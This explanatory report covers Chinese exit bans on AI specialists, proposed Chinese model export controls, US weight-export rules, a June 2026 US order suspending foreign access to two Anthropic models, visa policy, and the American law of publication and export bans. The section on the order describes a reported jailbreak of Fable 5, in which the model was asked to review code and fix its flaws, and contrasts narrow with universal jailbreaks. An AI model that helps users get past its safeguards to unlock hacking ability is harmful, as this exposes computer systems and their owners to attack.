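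The technology clause doesn't apply to foreigners, although the older law lets officials stop foreign criminal suspects from leaving. It also doesn't apply to Chinese-born researchers who have settled abroad and voluntarily become citizens of another country, because they automatically lose their Chinese nationality under Chinese law.

### The Manus case

The best-known exit ban on AI founders came before the regulation. Two Chinese nationals founded Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) reports that they moved partly to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI and to reach customers worldwide. In December 2025, Meta moved to buy the company for $2 billion.

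In Beijing's view, the sale would have transferred a promising company's technology and staff to an American rival all at once. CISTEC notes that the following March, news organisations reported that the Chinese authorities had barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country. According to Prior, the ban covered both founders. The government eventually ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Manus had moved to Singapore, but its founders were still Chinese citizens whom the authorities could detain at the border. That probably gave Beijing much of its leverage, because an order to cancel a deal between an American buyer and a Singapore-based company would be hard to enforce if everyone involved were abroad. The case also shows that the government could impose such bans without the new regulation, which made an existing practice more explicit.

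New rules on foreign investment followed, which let the government review overseas investments and transfers of assets for threats to national security, order investors to sell their shares, and fine those who don't comply. The Jerusalem Post reported that the rules did not specify which kinds of deal the government would forbid. Hamamoto cites a further provision, in force since 1 July 2026, that bars companies from moving prohibited technology abroad by sending staff or giving technical guidance. A founder who wanted to repeat Manus's move would therefore have to consider the investment rules as well as the travel rules, and both depend partly on which technologies are on the government's control list.

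### Controls on models and code

China has been much more open with its AI models than with its AI specialists. Most Chinese laboratories publish their source code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. *Two Loops* argues that this helps Chinese AI improve, because developers around the world adopt the free models, the laboratories learn from how people use them, and the improved models attract more users.

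On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent the past month discussing restrictions on overseas access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that the talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed penalties for leaking or stealing the technology, according to Nusca (2026) in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*.

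The evidence for this proposal is thin. The many articles about it rely on Reuters' anonymous sources, and the government had published no rule. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Later that month, the heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors to a major AI conference in Shanghai that they had felt no official pressure to close their models, and President Xi Jinping again praised open source at the event. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* warns that the consensus in favour of open weights may be less durable than the laboratories believe.

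If China limited overseas access to its AI models, a company that runs a closed model on its own servers could refuse foreign customers and keep serving Chinese ones. A company with an open-weight model would have to stop releasing it openly to anyone. Chinese universities and small companies that build on free models would then lose them too, unless the government found a way to share weights only within China.

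China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos to users, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which draws on the official documents, the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

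Some of the proposed bans are fairly narrow. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems. A general chatbot trained on public text seems to fit neither description, though some of its technology might still need a licence. The draft also covers the design of certain advanced AI chips.

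Officials distinguished between transferring a technology and letting someone use it. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the export rules for large models would not cover some digital services. Open weights are harder to classify because whoever downloads them receives the finished model but not the method behind it. Whether the catalogue changes how Chinese laboratories publish will depend largely on how the ministries treat open weights.

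The October draft is much better evidence of Chinese policy than the July report because the ministries published it themselves. It is also more modest than the strictest options in the earlier talks. The commerce ministry called the draft routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But the draft would lengthen the catalogue, and if the ministries adopt it, an engineer who shares one of the newly listed technologies without permission could face an exit ban under the July regulation.

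### Why China acted

Bloomberg's May report describes the travel controls as an attempt to protect Chinese technology and catch up with the United States. China's purpose therefore differs a little from that of a country trying to keep a lead. Because it is behind, it needs to keep its best engineers from leaving for American companies that can offer more money and computing power. According to InternetUA, officials became more worried about losing talent and technology after Meta's purchase of Manus.

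Beijing has not said that it imposed these measures because human-level AI was near. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about two months before the first reports of travel advice, and the model's success may have helped prompt the controls. But officials could see from R1 that Chinese engineers were worth poaching without believing that human-level AI was coming. The restrictions then tightened over a year and a half, much more slowly than in the crackdowns that forecasters imagine.

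American policy may have influenced China's discussions about limiting access to models. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Trivium China, notes that Washington was already working with companies to control who could use dangerous tools such as Anthropic's Mythos. Trivium believes Beijing wanted a similar power. If so, China might adopt controls in response to an American model that its own laboratories hadn't matched.

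Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted by Prior, sees a more general economic motive. He thinks Beijing is worried about a weak economy and wants to stop entrepreneurs, skilled workers and money from leaving. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that about $1 trillion of Chinese wealth left the country in 2025. Gao's explanation fits the exit regulation fairly well, since the regulation also tightens checks on agents who help people move abroad. It is less convincing for the approval system, which singles out people by the importance of their technical work.

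### What the controls may do to recruitment

The controls will keep some specialists in China, at least for a while. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, expects the controls to do more economic damage than the limits on moving money. She argues that a company can't easily replace an engineer who is unable to board a plane, or one who turns down a job overseas for fear of an indefinite ban. Chinese AI companies that sell abroad need staff to meet customers and set up foreign offices, but the staff who know the technology best are the most likely to need permission to travel.

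Ambitious specialists may also leave sooner. Bloomberg, as cited by InternetUA, concluded that the policy could force people with global ambitions to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Founders have a particular reason to leave early, because officials restrict people once their work becomes important. Manus's founders built their company in Beijing and moved it later. Having seen what happened to them, a student with a similar idea might start the company in Singapore, and China would then lose the whole business instead of stopping its sale.

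Travel restrictions may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning. Someone who leaves an American laboratory for a senior job at Alibaba might need permission for every later trip abroad, and so might their family. Britain's ban on the emigration of artisans kept some who had already left from coming home. This effect may matter less to China than it would have ten years ago, because much of its elite AI talent now develops inside its own technology companies. However, China would be most likely to restrict the specialists it most wants to bring back.

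*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by Li of the Singapore institute RSIS, suggests that elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder. China's own rules instead target the elite, but American visa limits and security checks also discourage less prominent people. Li thinks the main loss would be "the tacit layer", the practical know-how that people pass on by working together. A government that wants to keep its methods from rivals partly intends that loss, although Chinese engineers would also learn less from colleagues abroad.

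The controls are too recent for migration figures to confirm any of these forecasts. Whether engineers leave will depend largely on how often officials refuse trips. Engineers may regard the system as a nuisance and stay if they get permission within a few days, but seeing several colleagues lose their passports would give them reason to leave before they lose their own.

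## What has the United States done to restrict AI models and foreign researchers?

The United States has restricted AI models and foreigners' access to them, while China has mainly restricted its own specialists. The United States has also reversed itself repeatedly. In January 2025 it adopted a rule on exporting model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, then withdrew the order 18 days later. Its limits on foreign students and researchers have lasted longer, though some predate today's AI models.

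### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Joe Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced AI models, to any country. It made exceptions for companies from 18 friendly countries and territories. Officials covered the weights by adding a new category, 4E091, to the department's list of controlled goods and technologies.

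The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, explains why officials chose to control model weights. Model designs and supporting code are often public or fairly easy for a competitor to work out, but training new weights is much harder. Anyone who steals the weights can also copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Officials therefore wanted American companies that store their best weights abroad to keep them in well-guarded facilities.

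The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's proposed agreement. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training such a model in three months would take about 13,000 H100 chips, worth around $400 million, which only a handful of companies could afford.

Like MIRI's ceiling, this threshold would have become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms kept improving at the pace RAND reported for 2012 to 2023, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance would have fallen almost sevenfold between January 2025 and November 2026, when the department removed the category. A developer could then have matched a model at the threshold with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and exported the weights without a licence.

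Officials exempted open-weight models, as they usually do with published technology. They also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since foreigners could already download something better. Each stronger open-weight release, including a Chinese one, could therefore have exempted more closed models. A company could also have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights, which would have spread them far more widely than an export to one customer. A government that wanted to contain a dangerous model would have to restrict publication as well.

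The rule placed no new limits on remote use, so foreigners could still send requests to a model running on American servers. This matched the department's earlier view of what counts as an export. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), officials had long held that a foreigner who used software on an American server did not receive an export, as long as they couldn't download it or obtain its code.

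Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, though some accounts date its repeal to the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the department described its action inconsistently, writing in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

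The department had tried to settle the matter earlier in 2026, sending a final rule to the White House for review in February but withdrawing it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists category 4E091 among the provisions it removed.

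In June 2026, American regulations still contained a control on model weights that the Commerce Department had chosen not to enforce. That month, the department restricted two models by sending a letter to one company.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In April it had introduced an earlier version of Mythos, which it argued was too dangerous to release broadly because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 was based on Mythos, with safeguards to keep ordinary users from reaching that ability (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anyone who got past the safeguards might therefore be able to use a much more dangerous model.

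The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including that of its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by shortly after midnight. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

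The order was about foreigners and did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company wrote that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic served hundreds of millions of people, and online services don't normally check their users' citizenship, so a Canadian living in Chicago looks much like any other customer there.

The June order also went further than the usual rules on deemed exports because it covered every nationality. Under the usual rules, whether a company needs a licence generally depends on the technology and the person's nationality, so it might need one for a Chinese engineer but not for a British colleague. Permanent residents are normally exempt, but Anthropic's statement mentions no exception for them.

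Commerce could move this quickly because it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once, without public rulemaking. It used this power in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of its best AI chips to China. In April 2025 it did the same for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but agreed a few months later to let sales resume. The June letter worked in much the same way, but it restricted people's use of a model on American servers rather than chip sales. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) called the controls "unprecedented", and their legality was open to dispute.

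### Was the flaw serious?

The government said it had learned of a serious way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. The day after the order, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards.

If the government was right on both points, it had good reason to act fast. By Anthropic's own account, the model had dangerous hacking abilities that the safeguards kept the public from using. Once a method of bypassing the safeguards spread, foreign spies and criminals could use those abilities within hours, and officials couldn't undo the damage. If the company refused to fix the problem, the government also had few options short of an order. The letter's lack of detail makes more sense on this view, because a full description of the method could help attackers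 if it leaked.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one possible "jailbreak", a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. This one essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any bypass, and that people who defend computer systems used this ability every day.

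Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which work only in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It reported that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow one. It tried to make broad jailbreaks very hard to find, and it kept customer data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

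The two accounts conflict most directly on whether the technique gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's best argument is its comparison with GPT-5.5, because an independent tester could check it by giving both models the same code. But the comparison covers only the demonstration Anthropic saw. If the technique also worked on harder targets, where Mythos was far better than its competitors, the government's concern would be justified even though the first examples were trivial.

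The alleged refusal is harder to judge. Anthropic's statement doesn't describe a request to fix the flaw, and the company wrote that it believed the order was a misunderstanding. The two sides may have meant different things by fixing the flaw. A company can block one technique fairly quickly, but Anthropic believed nobody could yet make a model immune to every technique. An official who wanted a guarantee might have taken that answer as a refusal.

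Both sides also had interests in the outcome. Anthropic had reason to play down a flaw in its newest product, because it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public earlier that month and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. In February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic had sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

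Kahn reports that some observers regarded the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would stop people in Britain from using American models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, arguing that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a weapon often enough.

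The order also didn't match the danger well. A way around the safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the letter, as an export control, restricted only foreigners. The order wasn't meant to halt AI development. Anthropic's American staff could legally keep working on the models, but their foreign colleagues, on whom the company depended, could not use them. Ball suggested that some people worried about AI's existential risks might welcome the order anyway, because it could slow development.

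### How the models came back

The government partially cleared the models on 26 June, two weeks after the letter, and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that it did so after the Commerce Department had reviewed the security concerns and Anthropic had worked with officials. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

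The withdrawal doesn't settle who was right. The government may have found that the flaw was minor, or Anthropic may have improved the safeguards enough to satisfy officials. The way the models returned matters for any future restriction, because Anthropic needed officials' approval to sell its newest products again and lost business every day it waited. That put the government in a strong position to ask for changes, even though Congress had never passed a law requiring approval before a release.

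Anthropic objected to that lack of procedure more than to the government's power. Its statement supported letting the government block unsafe models if it used a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The letter created no such process. It dealt with two models from one company, so other developers couldn't learn from it how serious a flaw had to be to prompt an order, or what evidence would get one lifted.

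### Staged releases and a new vocabulary

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6, and limited its first release at the government's request. Developers sometimes limit releases by choice. Anthropic, for example, had given the April version of Mythos only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

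This arrangement resembles the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, but OpenAI had much less freedom to refuse than cryptographers did. The government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market for 18 days, and OpenAI could expect a similar letter if it refused. Because the government has shown it will use its emergency power, it may not need to use it often.

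In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let a Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before release. Such testing can find problems early, but it doesn't give a company lasting approval. Anthropic says it worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, but the Commerce Department still issued its order three days after the launch.

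In the autumn the administration began to describe AI as a larger national project. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

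The government now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, not just for the superhuman AI that safety researchers call "superintelligence". "SI semiconductors", for example, means AI chips. The order is therefore not evidence that the government believes a breakthrough has happened. But putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of the task force suggests that the president regards AI partly as a matter of national security.

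### From models back to chips

The November regulation that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also tightened controls on computing power. Chinese companies needed a licence to buy the best American AI chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in another country. An engineer in Shanghai could, for example, train a model in a Malaysian data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. Gayed (2026) calculates in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*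 that this period will end on 17 February 2027. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The regulation also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies can still supply their own data centres there if the exporter reports the shipments.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | June 2026 letter | November 2026 rule |
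|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Exports of AI chips and of large closed models' weights | Use of two Anthropic models | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies; chip exports to five more countries |
| Who was affected | Exporters to every country, with exceptions for allies | All foreign nationals directly; every user in practice | Chip exporters, data centres and their customers |
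| Time to comply | Four months | Hours | None for new exports; 90 days for existing services |
| Outcome | Never enforced; repealed in November 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | In force |

With 4E091 gone, the United States no longer has a standing export control written specifically for the weights of advanced models, though the government could still send another letter in an emergency. Its lasting restrictions apply mainly to chips, which officials can count and smugglers must physically move. The remote-access rule makes it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train a competing model, but does not stop the laboratory from learning an American method or using an American model.

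### Visas for students and researchers

The United States has mostly tried to protect sensitive knowledge by controlling who enters the country. Consular officers can send a visa application for a security review if the applicant plans to study or work in a sensitive technology. The government expanded these checks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and congressional auditors found in 2004 that reviews of science students and scholars took an average of 67 days. A delay that long can make a student miss a term, even if the application is never refused. The wait later fell to about two weeks.

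In 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing to one-year visas, instead of the five-year visas previously available. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", a policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. By that September the department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Biden kept the ban in force.

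This ban is a fairly crude way to protect AI methods. It screens applicants by where they have studied or worked, so it can exclude someone who has never done military research and admit a talented engineer from an unlisted university. It also doesn't cover undergraduates, who may join an American laboratory a few years later.

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader measure, promising to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in critical fields. About 277,000 Chinese students were in the United States at the most recent count. Within two weeks, Trump said Chinese students would remain welcome as part of a trade agreement, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. The administration had bargained with student visas, much as earlier governments had bargained with Qian Xuesen's freedom to leave.

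Other limits affected AI researchers but weren't aimed at them. In June 2025 Trump barred most citizens of 12 countries from entering the United States. One was Iran, which has long sent many engineers to American graduate schools. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for workers outside the country. Technology companies use these visas to hire skilled foreigners, and he said the fee was meant to protect American workers. A large AI company could afford it for a star researcher, but a university or small startup would find it much harder.

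Together with China's travel rules, these limits mean that an AI engineer in Beijing may need permission from China to leave and from the United States to enter. Unlike exit bans, the American rules don't stop anyone from taking a laboratory's methods home, and they may encourage people to leave. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry quoted by Kahn, predicted that the June order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China.

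The United States has also limited the work Americans may do for foreign companies. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Equipment suppliers withdrew staff from China within days of the rule's announcement, although it restricted only the work and not travel to China. A government could use the rule as a model for restricting work on AI.

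### Senator Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed something close to that in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban importing AI technology from China and exporting it to China. It would also forbid Americans to invest in Chinese AI, or to do AI research in China or with many Chinese companies, universities and other institutions. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, fines of up to $100 million.

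Hawley's bill would affect ordinary academic work far more than any measure the government has adopted. A professor in California and a former student at a Chinese university can now generally write a paper together on making AI models cheaper to train, as long as the work is unclassified and they intend to publish it. Under the bill, their collaboration could be illegal whatever the paper contained. Stanford University's AI Index found that researchers in the United States and China wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than those in any other pair of countries.

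The ban on imports could also apply to people who do no research. DeepSeek's weights are Chinese AI technology, so an American who downloaded them might be importing it. The bill doesn't mention open release, but its ban on exports, read broadly, could restrict it, because a U.S. company that posts weights for everyone also makes them available in China.

Hawley's bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A senator could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

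As of early December 2026, the United States has no general ban on publishing AI research and no exit ban on AI researchers. An academic who discovers a cheaper way to train models can ordinarily post it online without government permission, and an engineer who knows a laboratory's unpublished methods can fly to Beijing.

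## Could American law support travel bans and publication bans?

American law gives a president far more power over what companies export than over what citizens publish or where they travel. Officials can restrict foreigners' access to an AI model within hours, as they did in June 2026, although lawyers doubt they had the authority. A general ban on publishing AI research would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and a travel ban on a whole profession would probably fail in court too. Foreign researchers have weaker protection, and the government can persuade many citizens to sign away some of these freedoms.

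### Access to models

The Commerce Department based its June order on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence for a particular export if they see an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

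Both legal grounds have gaps. The 2018 act allows interim controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the June order had gone through no interagency review and didn't need one. The government could reply that it publicly listed AI as a candidate for such controls in 2018, but listing candidates is only the start of the process.

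The military-intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but they know of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said that officials never raised the matter. Even if true, the report would be a stronger reason to cut off China than to cut off countries such as Canada.

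Lawyers have a more basic doubt about whether someone who uses a model receives an export at all. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the government might try to control: the model's weights, its answers, and any access to it. Export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. The law also covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some answers, such as code a model could write for a cyberattack. But Commerce restricted access to two whole models rather than particular answers.

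A user in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question gets a paragraph back but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. A foreigner inside the United States receives a deemed export only if someone "releases" technology or source code to them. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the department's website in June 2026.

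Commerce's best reply is probably that if a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, a technique called distillation, then answering questions does hand over some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison is good, although distillation seems to work better in practice than reconstructing source code. Even a judge who accepted Commerce's argument might ask why it justified cutting off someone who asks ten questions a day, when a distiller needs millions of answers.

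Congress had been trying to close this gap for some time. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

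The bill covers any foreign person and any item under American export control, if Commerce decides that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. That is much broader than what members mostly discussed, which was Chinese companies that rent American chips. One of them described the bill as covering people from a few hostile countries. If a model counts as an item, Commerce could use the bill to restrict access to it, even for a Canadian in Chicago whose questions go to a server in Virginia. The department would have to keep congressional committees informed but wouldn't need their approval.

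The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, and was still pending when Commerce issued the June order. Mayer Brown's lawyers infer that Congress thought the department lacked this power. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also pass laws to remove doubt. The November rule on chips for data centres avoids this question because shipping a chip is plainly an export.

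On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under both export-control law and emergency law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). No judge ruled on whether using a model is an export, because Legion dropped the case once the models came back, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, confirms.

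Legion would have had a harder task than most people who challenge a federal agency. Such challenges normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions, but Congress exempted export controls from it. A challenger therefore has to show that Commerce went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution, not just that the order was unwise or poorly explained.

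The question could easily come back. In Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), two of Legion's lawyers point out that when Commerce withdrew the order, it reserved the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce set no criteria for a new order and offered no appeal. Another short order might also end before a judge could rule on it.

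### Weights and code

American export rules exclude published material, so they generally stop applying to a model's weights or code once a developer posts them for anyone to download. This exclusion clearly helps developers of open-weight models. Harvard Law Review's essay suggests that Anthropic might also have used it to resist the June order, but that looks doubtful, since Anthropic's customers received the models' answers but never the software.

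But Commerce wrote the exclusion into its own regulations and can narrow it without asking Congress. It did so in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun. These files stay under export control even after someone posts them online, if a machine can use them more or less directly. Officials who wanted to stop the release of open weights could copy this rule, because a machine can also use a weights file directly.

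A president might instead turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. It allows quick action against foreign threats, but a 1988 amendment bars presidents from using it to block "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress extended the protection to every format in 1994. In 2020, two federal judges relied on the amendment to block restrictions that President Donald Trump, acting alone, had placed on TikTok, because the app carries its users' videos. Congress passed its own law in 2024 to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025.

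The amendment might protect a weights file, which is information in digital form. It applies less clearly to a model's answers, because the Treasury, which runs sanctions, applies it only to material that already exists, and a model generates its answer after the user asks. The amendment also doesn't limit Commerce's ordinary export controls, which now rest on the separate 2018 act.

If Commerce used its ordinary powers to ban the release of weights, developers would probably challenge the ban under the First Amendment. Their best precedents come from the fight over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish it. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers express ideas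 in source code, much as mathematicians do in equations, so the licensing system was a prior restraint. The system was unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and didn't have to defend a refusal in court.

The panel confined its ruling to source code that people can read and left open whether object code is speech. The ruling is no longer a precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the encryption rules before the rehearing.

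Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting but narrower victory. He wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his computer law course. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that the government may regulate what code does when a computer runs it, if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. The judges didn't decide whether the encryption rules met that standard, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new, looser rules.

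No appeals court has decided whether model weights are speech. Developers can argue that sharing weights is part of a scientific conversation, because researchers study them, modify them and publish them alongside papers. The government would answer that weights are billions of numbers that come from a training process, and that nobody writes them or reads them as text. On this view, they are more like object code than like Bernstein's program. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida wasn't prepared to treat even the chatbot's words as speech.

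Courts would probably give model weights some First Amendment protection but allow a narrow ban on publishing them. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because anyone could run the program to copy films. A ban on releasing models that could help a novice make a biological weapon might survive on the same reasoning. A ban on releasing any model without permission from an official who doesn't have to give reasons would have the defects the judges found in Bernstein's case.

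### Papers and methods

A paper that describes a training method only explains an idea to a reader, so it gets much stronger protection than a program does. The leading case is from 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication by six votes to three. The majority agreed only that courts must presume a prior restraint is unconstitutional, and that the government hadn't overcome that presumption. Lawyers usually quote Justice Potter Stewart's test, which requires the government to show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

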